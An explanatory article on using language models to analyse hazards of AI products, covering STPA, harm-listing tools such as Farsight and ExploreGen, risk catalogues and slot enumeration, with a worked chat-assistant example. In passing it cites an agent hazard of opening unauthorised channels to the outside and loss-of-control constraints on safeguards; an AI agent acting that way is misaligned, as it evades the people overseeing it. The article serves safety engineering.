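# Using language models to analyse the hazards of AI systems

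## What a hazard analysis is and what changes when the system contains a language model

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people work out, before anything has gone wrong, how a system could cause harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, trace the discipline to the years around the Second World War, when military operators saw that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in design and in the human side of operations. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have used it ever since. Since 2023, researchers have used language models, the kind of AI system that runs ChatGPT, for parts of this work, and some have used them to analyse products that themselves contain a language model. These cases involve an *analysing model*, which drafts the hazard analysis, and a *target system*, the product being analysed.

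### STPA on a shop's chat assistant

Much of this work uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), whose standard text is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents that treats safety as a control problem and a broken part as only one of the things that can go wrong. On this view, reliability and safety are different properties, and a system can be unsafe even when every part does what its designers specified. For example, slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, mention a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

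Suppose a shop selling household appliances adds a chat assistant to its website. A language model reads the customer's messages, answers questions about products, looks up orders, issues refunds below a set amount, and can pass the conversation to a member of staff.

The first step of STPA defines the purpose of the analysis. The analysts list the system's stakeholders and what each one values, then turn each value into a *loss*, an outcome that the stakeholder wants to avoid. For the shop, losses include injury to a customer, a leak of somebody's address, money paid to a fraudster, and worse service for people who write in their second language. (Tools made for product teams tend to use the term *harm*, meaning a loss that a particular person or group suffers.) The analysts then derive *hazards* from the losses. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case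 set of outside conditions. One hazard here is that the shop's service has given a customer instructions that allow a gas heater in a closed bedroom. Nobody gets hurt if the customer uses the heater on a terrace. Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because the shop can control what advice its website gives but not where the customer uses the heater.

They also warn against listing a cause as a hazard, which is an easy mistake to make with language models. "The model makes things up" is a cause, like "brake failure". It describes a fault in one part of the system, and an analyst who starts there may overlook other ways wrong advice can reach the customer, such as an outdated manual in the product database. As a rule of thumb, they suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and refining those later. Each hazard can then be restated as a constraint, for example that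 the service must not give customers instructions that contradict the manufacturer's safety rules.

The second step is to map who or what directs what. This map is called the *control structure*, and a *controller* is any person, program or organisation in it that issues control actions. The shop's product team controls the assistant by choosing the model, writing its standing instructions (the system prompt) and connecting its tools, and it gets transcripts and complaint figures back as feedback. The assistant controls the refund tool. Support staff can take over a conversation, and the shop's managers are above them all. An arrow on the map means only that one party can send commands to another, not that the commands will be obeyed. Leveson and Thomas wrote this caution with pilots and air traffic control in mind, but it applies at least as well to a system prompt, since a language model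 may not follow its instructions. Sometimes drawing the map is enough to reveal a flaw. For example, if nobody at the shop ever sees the transcripts of refund conversations, the product team is issuing commands without knowing their effects.

In step three, the analysts check each control action to find *unsafe control actions*, meaning those that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The handbook lists four ways this can happen.

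| What is wrong with the action | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The assistant does not pass the conversation to staff when a customer reports a smell of gas |
| It leads to a hazard when the controller provides it | The assistant issues a refund when the person asking is not the buyer |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant shows a delivery address before the customer has logged in |
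| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The product team stops reading transcripts two days after a change of model |

These entries depend mostly on context. The refund tool is meant to issue refunds, and only the circumstances make a refund unsafe. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but the proof cannot cover the contexts, because somebody still has to think of details such as the smell of gas. A program that produces hundreds of suggestions therefore looks useful at this point.

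In step four, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen and how a correct action could fail to have its effect. For example, the system prompt might tell the assistant to call staff when a customer mentions a gas leak, but the assistant might not recognise one when a customer writes that the heater smells of eggs. Or the product team might believe that the payment software enforces the refund limit, when the limit is only a sentence in the prompt. The handbook calls this kind of mistaken belief a flaw in the controller's process model, meaning its picture of what it controls. Beginners can get stuck at this step, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can see where the gaps are. The scenarios lead to new constraints, design changes and tests, after which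 the analysts revise the map and repeat the analysis.

An analysis of a real design looks much the same. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) considers a system that would answer military planners' questions about orders more than 100 pages long. The loss was a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard was a wrong answer from the system. The talk lists 17 unsafe control actions. Only four belong to the language model: a false answer, a late answer, no answer, and an answer that reveals something it should not. The rest belong to the retrieval software, the interfaces, the system as a whole, and a human who does not check the output. Schulker then compared the 17 with the metrics in the research literature and found none for measuring the security risks.

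Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that engineers often contrast with STPA. Analysts first list every function of a component, system or process and the ways each could fail. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

### What makes an AI target system hard to analyse

Nobody can write that opening list for the shop's assistant. The assistant has the few functions the shop intended, plus whatever else the underlying model can do when a customer asks, such as translating a letter or giving an opinion on a rash. STPA works better here because its analysts start from losses, and the list of losses stays fairly short however many uses people find for the assistant. But step three is open-ended again, because the possible contexts for a refund now include any conversation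 anyone might have with the assistant.

A second difficulty is that the model's behaviour comes from training, and no document specifies it. An engineer can check a misbehaving valve controller against its specification, but a language model has nothing comparable. Misbehaviour may also be the wrong word, because each AI in a system might run exactly as its training shaped it and still lead to a hazard (*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that combined STPA with machine learning, many of them about vehicles, ships and robots. According to the survey's table, all but two modelled only the system in operation, although the root cause of a failure may lie in the model's data, training process or architecture. Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which extends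 the control structure to include data preparation and the individual layers of the network, but a shop that rents its model from a supplier can inspect neither.

A hazard analysis can also go out of date when the supplier retires a version of the model, the product team rewrites the prompt, or somebody connects a new tool. Some constraints are especially easy to break through such changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes one that requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities at all times. A more capable model can break that constraint even if the safeguards stay the same. The problem grows with *AI agents*, language models that act through tools over many steps, for instance by running code or sending messages. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, works from 18 example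 hazards for one such agent, including that it opens unauthorised channels to the outside.

### Why people turned to language models

Developers of AI products seldom carry out a hazard analysis. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who build complex systems, advise on them or teach the subject. The interviewees said that formal analysis happens mainly where regulation requires it, as in aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, they said, teams often skip it because it has a reputation for being slow and nobody is sure what good practice looks like. One interviewee had tried a new method at a company, which appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another said the work never ends, because the team has to start again as soon as it has finished reviewing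 what exists. Interviewees also found it difficult to break an AI system into components to find the source of a problem. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, but the larger study by Rismani and colleagues also suggests that practitioners lack the relevant skills. Its 30 participants, from six companies, worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning but had no expertise in safety engineering.

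So the method needs scarce experts and a lot of time, and the teams in question have little of either. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, hope to reduce both obstacles by having a language model do part of the work. Martelaro and colleagues report another obstacle, which no model will remove. Some organisations prefer not to look for hazards because knowing about them could make the organisation culpable.

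The idea of using a chatbot for hazard analysis began with conventional machinery. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, described a water heater to ChatGPT in three versions of growing complexity and put 78 questions to it. Each question paired a control action with one of the standard ways it can go wrong. They asked, for example, whether the controller could bring the outflowing water above 90 degrees by switching the heater on too early. They then marked every word of the answers. Of the 78 answers, 50 (64%) contained something correct and useful and 46 contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which is discouraging for such a familiar machine. Diemert and Weber did not mean ChatGPT to replace the analyst, and they found that even a wrong explanation often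 prompted them to think further. They also had to state in the description that there were no other dangerous events, because otherwise the answers strayed to events they had not listed, such as the tank freezing. Those additions were a nuisance for the experiment but might have been the most useful part for someone searching for hazards.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still fall well short of experts on conventional systems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, using *SAFARI*, a benchmark built from industrial records. The test cases came from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed for the car industry. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which the car produces unintended drive force. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for describing the chain of events from the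 malfunction to the accident was 0.200 out of 1. The models repeatedly left out details such as a bend in the road or a slippery surface. The marking may explain some of these poor results, because another language model marked the answers by comparing them with the engineers' text. In one error that Wu and colleagues print, the engineers mention a downhill road that is missing from the printed summary of the scenario.

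The clearer weakness was in judging risk. For the grade that determines how strict a car's safety requirements must be, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.261, where 1 is perfect and rare grades count as much as common ones. A short set of fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Of the cases that the engineers had graded as needing special safety requirements, the models graded 14.9% as needing none, and this share rose to 41.0% when they were asked to write out their reasoning first. Wu and colleagues conclude that current models suit exploration and documentation better than unsupervised risk assessment.

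Cars and water heaters have long accident records and experts who can write a reference answer. A chat assistant has much less of both, so results from machinery apply to it only loosely. Three questions remain open for AI products. Do language models find the hazards of these products, including ones their builders would miss? Can the analysis be trusted when the product runs on a model much like the one analysing it? And can a new analysis be ready before the next change of model or prompt makes it out of date?

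## Listing possible harms from a description of an AI product

The simplest way to look for hazards with a language model is to describe the product and ask the model who might get hurt. This requires no control structure diagram or knowledge of safety engineering, so a product team can do it on the day it writes its first prompt. Several research groups have built tools for this. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe an early one, Farsight, in *FARSIGHT*. They developed it at Google and tested it in a proper experiment with 42 of the company's employees.

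### From a prompt to a tree of harms

Farsight is an add-on for the software in which people write and test prompts. The shop's product team could use it while writing the system prompt for the chat assistant. Each time the team ran the prompt, Farsight would turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare this with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A warning symbol would show how many reports are similar to the prompt. Wang and colleagues use this number as a proxy for risk, but it is a loose one because it measures how much a prompt resembles past news. A product that could hurt people in a new way might set off no warning.

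Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the related reports and a few possible uses of the product, each with one harm. A language model (PaLM 2 in the published version) writes the uses and sorts them into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse. From there the team can open a larger window and build a tree.

1. The model sums up the prompt, and the team corrects the summary.
2. The model proposes uses. For the shop, these might include a customer asking how to set up a heater, a carer ordering for an elderly relative, and a stranger trying to find out where somebody lives.
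3. The team clicks on a use, and the model proposes the people it affects. For the stranger, these might be the customer named in the order and everyone else at that address.
4. The team clicks on a person, and the model proposes harms, such as an unwanted visit from a former partner.

At every step the team can rewrite an entry, delete it, or have the model regenerate everything below it. The team can also add its own harms and rate how severe each one is. An empty box sometimes shows a short question, such as "increased labor?", to prompt new ideas.

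Each level of the tree depends on the one above. If neither the model nor the team thinks of the stranger, they will miss the harms to that household, however well the model does the last step. Correcting the list of uses therefore matters more than deleting a silly harm at the end.

### The experiment at Google

Few of Farsight's intended users think about harms without being reminded to. Of the ten Google employees in a preliminary study, six had no expertise in responsible AI (work on the social and ethical effects of AI), and none of those six usually considered harms while writing prompts.

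Half of the 42 participants in the main study were software engineers. Each participant first spent ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then analysed a classifier that detects toxic text, using one of three tools, each assigned to 14 people. The first tool was Farsight, and the second was Farsight Lite, which has the warning symbol and sidebar but no tree. The third was a written guide that combined Microsoft's instructions for harm modelling with a published taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, everyone listed harms without help again, for an article summariser.

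In this last round, the people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms on average than in the first. Those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. All three groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone cannot explain the gains. However, Wang and colleagues tested each group's change against zero and did not directly test whether the changes differed between groups. They also suspect that the guide tired some people out, since three of its users did noticeably worse afterwards, and this may explain part of the gap.

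The tree, the most elaborate part of the tool, did not raise the count. Wang and colleagues write that the full version beat the lighter one on all measures, but here the lighter version had the higher average, 3.00 compared with 2.42. With 14 people in each group, this difference probably means little.

Twenty-eight of the 42 participants also analysed a fourth product, a maths tutor, so that each of them used both the guide and one version of Farsight. They listed about four more harms with either version than with the guide. This result is less impressive than the result for unaided work, because the model had written many of the entries and participants only had to pick those they agreed with and would report to their colleagues.

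The participants also thought aloud, and in the first round most of them began with something the model could get wrong, such as a false summary. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against listing causes as hazards in this way. After using any of the three tools, more participants began with a person using the product in some situation. The shift was largest with Farsight, whose users also paid more attention to bystanders and to harms that follow from other harms.

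Some of the best ideas came from the model and a person together. The tool suggested that a personnel department might screen job applicants with the toxicity classifier, which would reject some of them unfairly. One participant added that this would damage the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. Another combined two separate suggestions, that moderators might use the classifier and that hate groups might use it to find recruits, and concluded that the moderators might receive death threats.

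Other suggestions divided the participants. One was that scammers might use the maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims, which some found relevant and others absurd. Several people also said the lists made them anxious, because Farsight offered no way to deal with the harms it listed. Because participants did the last round straight after using the tool, the experiment cannot show whether the change in their thinking lasted.

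### What the quality ratings can support

Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored all 989 harms from the study to check whether the additional ones were worth reading. Three raters scored each harm's likelihood and severity on a four-point scale, without knowing which tool had produced it. No tool significantly changed the average scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tools helped people find more harms of the same quality.

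However, the raters barely agreed. Weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one harm was damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary. Its three raters gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

For a rough estimate, suppose that kappa approximates *r*, the reliability of a single rater. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For three raters this is 0.33 for likelihood and 0.23 for severity, so at least two thirds of the variation in the scores is unrelated to the harms themselves. This noise shrinks any real difference between tools by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability. If one tool's harms were truly less severe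 by one standard deviation, the scores would show a drop of only about half a standard deviation. Averaging over each participant's full list recovers some of the loss. But with 14 people per tool, the study could still easily have missed a moderate fall in quality, and a non-significant result does not show that two groups are equal.

Wang and colleagues argue that the raters disagreed because people with different backgrounds see harm differently, and that more or better raters would not remove the disagreement. They may well be right, but the claim about quality would still lack support, because an average of 1, 3 and 4 does not represent anyone's view if the raters hold different standards. The panel also consisted of AI specialists, with no teachers or job applicants who might have to live with the products. The increase in the number of harms still holds because it does not depend on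 the raters, but it is unknown whether the additional harms were as good as the others.

The study also had no reference list of harms, so it could not measure which ones participants missed. A participant could add three plausible harms and still overlook a harm that later occurs and injures someone.

### Harm examples and sorted uses

Farsight builds on AHA!, an earlier tool by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023). According to *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), AHA! takes a plan for deploying an AI system and has a language model write examples of harm to particular stakeholders, so that people can think through how a failure would affect each of them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes these examples as vignettes. A vignette about one customer and one wrong refund is probably easier to discuss than the word "fraud". Wang and colleagues mention that the evaluation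 consisted of interviews with responsible-AI researchers. Such interviews can show whether specialists find the examples useful, but not whether a product team ends up with a better list than it would have written alone.

Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreGen*, focus on listing uses, the starting point of Farsight's tree. Their tool prompts GPT-4 for uses of a technology across 46 areas of life, because they expected a general request to return only the best-known ones. Each use has five parts: the area, the purpose, the technical capability, who runs the system and whom it affects. GPT-4 also labels each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and the tool drops the unlikely ones. A second prompt includes the text of the EU AI Act and tells GPT-4 to classify each remaining use as prohibited, high-risk, or limited or low risk, and to give its reasoning and any relevant passage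 from the Act.

Herdel and colleagues tested ExploreGen on facial recognition with 25 practitioners. The 13 compliance experts among them judged 94.5% of the risk classes correct. The 12 developers did not see the risk classes and considered most of the uses only slightly risky for society, although more than half were high-risk or prohibited. The generated list also covered 96% of the uses that Herdel and colleagues had found in a literature review. Such attempts to measure completeness are rare, but this test was easy because the model's training data probably included the uses that researchers write about.

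A product's legal class determines which duties the law places on it, but does not identify its hazards. A product with few legal duties can still give a customer dangerous advice, such as to run a gas heater in a closed bedroom.

The same prompts produced the 138 uses in a public guide to facial recognition, presented in *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024). Forty people recruited online had come up with only 22 valid uses, but the comparison is unfair because they were writing emails to regulators for or against particular uses and had not been asked for a complete list. Bogucka and colleagues, with three compliance experts, agreed with GPT-4 on the legal class of 90% of the uses. The disagreements concerned 14 uses that the experts thought were described too vaguely to classify, all of which GPT-4 had put in the low-risk class. This is worse than erring towards high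 risk, because missing information in a hazard analysis is a reason to ask for more. Wu and colleagues found a similar tendency towards leniency in their tests on cars.

Eight raters also checked the risks that the model had written for each use and accepted 93% of them. Agreement was again low, with an intraclass correlation of 25%, partly because a few scattered objections can lower the figure when raters accept nearly everything. The low figure still suggests that raters seldom objected to the same risks, which makes it hard to say which 7% should be removed.

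### Teams with a newer model

All of these tests used models from 2023 or 2024, and none of them looked at people working together. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops with 54 people, some with a GPT-4.1 assistant built into the team's shared whiteboard and some without. The assistant could give hints, refine ideas, group notes and look up real incidents. Six teams discussed a companion chatbot and four discussed a system for allocating donor kidneys.

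| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

Govers and colleagues report that assistance produced 48% more ideas for the chatbot, which matches these counts. They report 22% more for the kidney system, but the counts give 41%. Most of the additional ideas for both systems were benefits and mitigations, so the tool helped less with finding hazards than the overall increases suggest. Of the 79 additional ideas for the chatbot, 16 were risks, which raised the number of risks by 20%. Of the 40 for the kidney system, 4 were risks, which raised the number by about 10%.

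The ratings in this study are more reliable than Farsight's. Five raters with a background in law or AI engineering scored each idea, and their agreement (Kendall's W of 0.71) corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.64 between pairs of raters. They rated the chatbot risks from assisted teams as more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more novel. For the kidney system, neither plausibility nor severity differed significantly. Govers and colleagues attribute this to expertise, arguing that a team can only build on suggestions it understands.

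The design has a serious weakness, though, because each of the ten workshops used a different combination of product, brainstorming method and assistance, with only one team per combination. If one team were unusually talkative, the difference would look the same as an effect of the tool.

The participants' comments on timing are still useful. An earlier version of the assistant posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, and people called it intrusive and patronising. The final version responded only when asked, and teams preferred to write down their own ideas first and turn to the model when they got stuck. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the model. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of its suggestions when time was short, and a busy product team would probably be using them under the same pressure.

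GPT-4.1 is much less capable than the models of late 2026, and comparable trials using those models are hard to find. A newer model might well be better at suggesting harms, but only a new trial could show whether teams using it end up with better lists.

### Starting from a catalogue

A model can also start from a *risk catalogue*, a published list of kinds of AI risk, and decide which entries apply to the product. *GUARD-D-LLM* (Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) collects 30 broad risks and 95 narrower ones from earlier research and assigns each broad risk to its own agent, a language model with one narrow job. The user enters a title and a short description, and the tool prompts for further details, such as the data sources, user groups and monitoring arrangements. Each agent then judges how its risk applies. Another agent searches the web for known problems with the product's software and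 datasets and keeps the top three for each. The tool scores all these risks for severity and likelihood, removes the low-scoring ones, ranks the rest and suggests countermeasures.

The web search is a sensible addition, because a fixed list goes out of date. Removing the low-scoring risks is harder to defend, because it lets a model decide which risks people never see, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested had a weak point in judging how serious a risk is. Narayanan and Vishwakarma report no measurements of how well the tool works. They list its likely failings, including false alarms, missed risks and poor results for specialised products, and recommend using it alongside experts.

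IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus is a larger project of the same kind. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue that groups risks by where they arise: in the training data or other input, while the model is running, in its output, or outside the technology. Each entry has a definition and a reason for concern. The user describes a product, and a language model picks the entries that deserve attention. The software also links IBM's entries to those in other catalogues, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, and to tests and countermeasures. If the model picks "prompt injection attack" for the shop's assistant, the team can go straight from that entry to software that detects such attacks, which is the kind of help Farsight's users had wanted but lacked.

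Bagehorn and colleagues do not report a test of the model's picks either. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) gives a hint that the picks may be unstable. The researchers described each product from the viewpoint of several stakeholders and paraphrased every description. They then ran Nexus on every version and pooled the results into what they call the complete set of risks. Pooling only makes sense if different wordings can produce different risks. A team that enters one description might therefore get only some of the risks the tool could find, and even the pooled set contains only risks that the tool picked.

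Past incidents can also serve as a catalogue. Farsight's users rated its news reports lower than its other features, partly because many had little to do with their prompts. Tang and colleagues tried to improve the matching with RiskLens, which draws on 2,034 incidents. It compares a product with each incident on eight features, such as the field of use and the kind of user. Each matching feature adds a learned weight to the incident's score, as does similarity between the two texts. In comparisons with a simpler method, a language model preferred RiskLens's choices 86.2% of the time. But the weights were learned from GPT-4o's relevance scores, so much of that preference may only reflect agreement between language models about relevance. The 21 people who tried RiskLens found gaps in its set of features, so Tang and colleagues added 13 more, including which vulnerable groups a product affects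 and what safeguards it already has.

### What each kind of list leaves out

None of these studies ran an open listing and a catalogue tool on the same product, so the evidence on what each one misses is indirect. An open listing seems likely to miss dull risks that the description does not hint at. For example, IBM's catalogue includes licence terms that forbid certain uses of a model, data of uncertain origin, and safety tests that do not resemble real use. A model would probably not list these from a description about refunds and heaters.

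The harms listed also depend on who lists them. In the workshops, the model's risks mostly concerned what the AI itself could do wrong, even though the assistant's prompts included a taxonomy of six categories to widen its coverage. People thought more about society and the long term. Bogucka and colleagues saw the same focus on society in their 40 volunteers, who named 18 valid risks, 11 of them about wider social effects, and hardly mentioned technical failures. The Google employees, by contrast, started from technical failures and needed help to think about people. So the same suggestions could show one team risks it had missed but repeat what another team already knows.

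A catalogue covers the dull risks but has little that is specific to the product at hand. IBM's entry "incomplete advice" applies to the shop's assistant, but a team could tick it without thinking of a gas heater in a bedroom. Govers and colleagues warned their teams that "mental health" is too broad a risk for a developer to act on, whereas a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot is specific enough to design against. Many catalogue entries are as broad as "mental health", and some, such as "hallucination", are causes in STPA's terms.

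The written guide in the Farsight study contained a taxonomy, so it offers some evidence of how taxonomies affect people. Several of the guide's users called the taxonomy a mental checklist, and some began to think more about under-represented groups. The guide was less effective than Farsight at getting users to consider misuse or harms that follow from other harms. It also included step-by-step instructions, so these results may not be due to the taxonomy alone.

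Using both methods seems worthwhile because they fail in different ways. A team could write its own list first, then ask a model for more uses and more people, and finally check the list against a catalogue for gaps. But all these tools start from a description, and whoever writes it can be wrong about the product. If the shop's team wrongly trusts the payment software to stop large refunds, the description will still say that the assistant issues refunds up to a set amount, and nothing in it will point a model to the mistake. To find it, somebody has to ask what enforces the limit and how the team would learn that it had failed. An STPA-based analysis starts with these questions.

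## Analysing how an AI product or agent is controlled

Hong and colleagues tried such an analysis on an app that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o to help with a modified version of STPA. They deliberately chose a product that looks harmless. They modelled the app on a real assistant inside ChatGPT, which has a system prompt and gets facts about trails from the AllTrails website. As far as they knew, the only other controls on the assistant were ChatGPT's own safeguards.

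### A trail app with 1,159 hazards

GPT-4o first suggested stakeholders. The prompts encouraged it to include people whom the app affects only indirectly, so the final list of 20 included local businesses and trail managers as well as hikers and developers. The model then proposed what each stakeholder values and turned each value into a loss, producing 145 losses. It wrote about eight hazards for each loss, 1,159 in total. This took a few minutes and cost less than 2 US dollars, but a person needs far longer to read the result. GPT-4o then merged similar entries into 50 hazards, with people deciding how fine the distinctions should be.

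Some of them were useful. Hong and colleagues write that without the analysis they would not have thought of the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. However, this was not one of the three hazards they took further, which were poor personalisation, the lack of a dashboard for monitoring the app, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent or see their data.

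The existing app had hardly any controls to analyse, so Hong and colleagues used the second step of STPA to design some. The model proposed 10 to 15 for each hazard, and people selected, changed and merged them. They liked the suggestion to let users connect their social media or fitness accounts so that the app could personalise its recommendations. But this would also give the app much more personal data, which makes the consent hazard worse. A control added for one hazard therefore has to be analysed too.

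For the last two steps, Hong and colleagues analysed one control action, in which data scientists change the language model or its prompt. GPT-4o suggested that the data scientists might upgrade too early, because they trust a new version without testing how it works with the trail website, or act too late, because they have more data than they can handle. While reviewing the results, Hong and colleagues noticed that their own monitoring plan was naive. It didn't ensure that anybody looked at the dashboard, and an operator who did look might give up after too many alerts. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. This is probably the best result in the paper, because a tool that only lists harms wouldn't cover whether anybody reads the dashboard.

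Hong and colleagues present the example as an illustration in a position paper. It has no baseline, so nobody knows what the same people would have found without GPT-4o or with a simple list of harms. It also has no reference list of hazards against which to count the ones the analysis missed. The figure of 1,159 shows that the model can easily write a lot, but not that it finds most of what could go wrong. Hong and colleagues want developers to keep judging what is relevant and severe, and they warn that developers without safety training may analyse hazards more superficially.

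### Is a missing dashboard a hazard?

Some of the 50 entries would not count as hazards under the *STPA Handbook*, because they do not describe a state of the whole system. The handbook also requires a hazard to be a state that the designers want to prevent altogether. For example, "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly, even though they can crash.

Hong and colleagues print four of their hazards. The last column of this table shows how an analyst might rewrite them.

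| Listed hazard | Problem | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|
| The app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions | Combines two hazards, but is otherwise sound | The app recommends a trail during a flood or fire warning |
| The app lacks a central dashboard for monitoring performance and user feedback | Names a missing part | The app keeps giving trail information that users have reported as wrong |
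| The app lacks a mechanism for withdrawing consent or seeing one's data | Names a missing part | The app uses someone's data after that person has withdrawn consent |
| The app does not personalise its recommendations effectively | Mostly restates the loss "lack of personalisation" | The app recommends a steep trail to someone who has asked for step-free access |

The missing dashboard is a gap in the feedback to the people who run the app and does not hurt anyone by itself. STPA has a place for such gaps in the control structure and the loss scenarios. The distinction between a gap and a hazard matters when the team restates each hazard as a constraint. "The app lacks a dashboard" becomes "the app must have a dashboard", and the team can meet that constraint with a dashboard that nobody reads, which is the weakness Hong and colleagues later found in their plan. Similarly, a consent button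 that does nothing would satisfy the constraint made from the third entry as GPT-4o wrote it. The reworded version of the dashboard entry becomes "the app must stop giving information that users have reported as wrong". A dashboard might help with that, but so might a rule that removes a trail after several complaints. The handbook advises against constraints that prescribe a solution because the team may then overlook a better one.

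The list mixes hazards, causes and missing features, so its length is a poor measure of how many hazards the model found. Its breadth is defensible, because Hong and colleagues deliberately looked beyond the usual boundaries of an STPA, and a team would also want to know that it has no dashboard.

The unsafe control actions have a similar weakness. According to the handbook, each one should name the controller, the type of error, the action, the context that makes the action unsafe, and the resulting hazard. One printed entry is that delayed control actions can cause inefficiency, poor performance and user frustration. It gives consequences instead of the context, which the handbook lists as a common mistake, and a team could not write a rule from it. A more useful entry would be that the data scientists keep the old prompt after the trail website changes the format of its answers.

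### One blank for every way an action can go wrong

A model writing a long free-form analysis can skip an action or a type of error without anyone noticing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prevents this with *slot enumeration*. The model still writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary code then uses the control structure to create one blank, or slot, for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with a specific unsafe action or explain why that type does not apply. Each unsafe action then gets another slot for the constraint that would prevent it. In runs with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Tetteh and colleagues also applied the tool to itself.

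Suppose the shop replaces its chat assistant with an AI agent that can read customers' accounts, issue refunds and send email. A permission layer, an ordinary program between the agent and its tools, allows or blocks each request. A human supervisor can approve the agent for refunds above a set limit and can later revoke that approval. The agent has three actions, and the permission layer and the supervisor have two each. Each of these seven actions has four types of error, so the code creates 28 slots.

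The shop wants to prevent three hazards, among others:

- H1: The service reveals a customer's data to somebody else.
- H2: The service pays out money that it does not owe.
- H3: The service leaves a customer without a safety warning that the shop has issued.

Nine of the 28 slots might look like this when the model has filled them.

| Controller and action | Type of error | Entry | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
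| Agent reads an account | Provided | The agent opens an account when the person in the chat has not logged in | H1 |
| Agent reads an account | Stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps an account open after the customer has left and somebody else is using the same computer | H1 |
| Agent issues a refund | Provided | The agent issues a refund when the shop has already paid one for the same order | H2 |
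| Agent sends an email | Missing | The agent does not send the recall notice when a customer has bought the recalled heater | H3 |
| Agent sends an email | Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends order details to a new address before the customer has confirmed it | H1 |
| Permission layer allows a request | Provided | The layer allows an email when it contains another customer's details | H1 |
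| Permission layer blocks a request | Provided | The layer blocks a recall notice when the notice goes to more people than the limit for mass email | H3 |
| Supervisor approves large refunds | Stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because an approval is a single command; one that stands for too long counts as a late or missing revocation | None |
| Supervisor revokes approval | Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supervisor revokes the approval an hour after a series of fraudulent refunds has begun | H2 |

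The blocked recall notice shows why it helps to treat safeguards as controllers. Because the shop added the permission layer to prevent harm, a team would naturally ask what happens when it lets a harmful action through. To fill in the slots, the model must also cover the case where the layer blocks a useful one. The resulting constraint might be that the layer must let recall notices through regardless of the limit on mass email.

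A reviewer can learn a lot from the slots that the model has marked as not applicable. According to the handbook, the fourth type of error applies only to actions that last for some time. Reading an account is the only such action in the shop's system, so six of the 28 slots are empty for this reason. Any other slot marked as not applicable may still be right, but it deserves a second look. It would be wrong, for example, to leave out a double refund because the permission layer would block it. The handbook rules this out because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard might fail as well.

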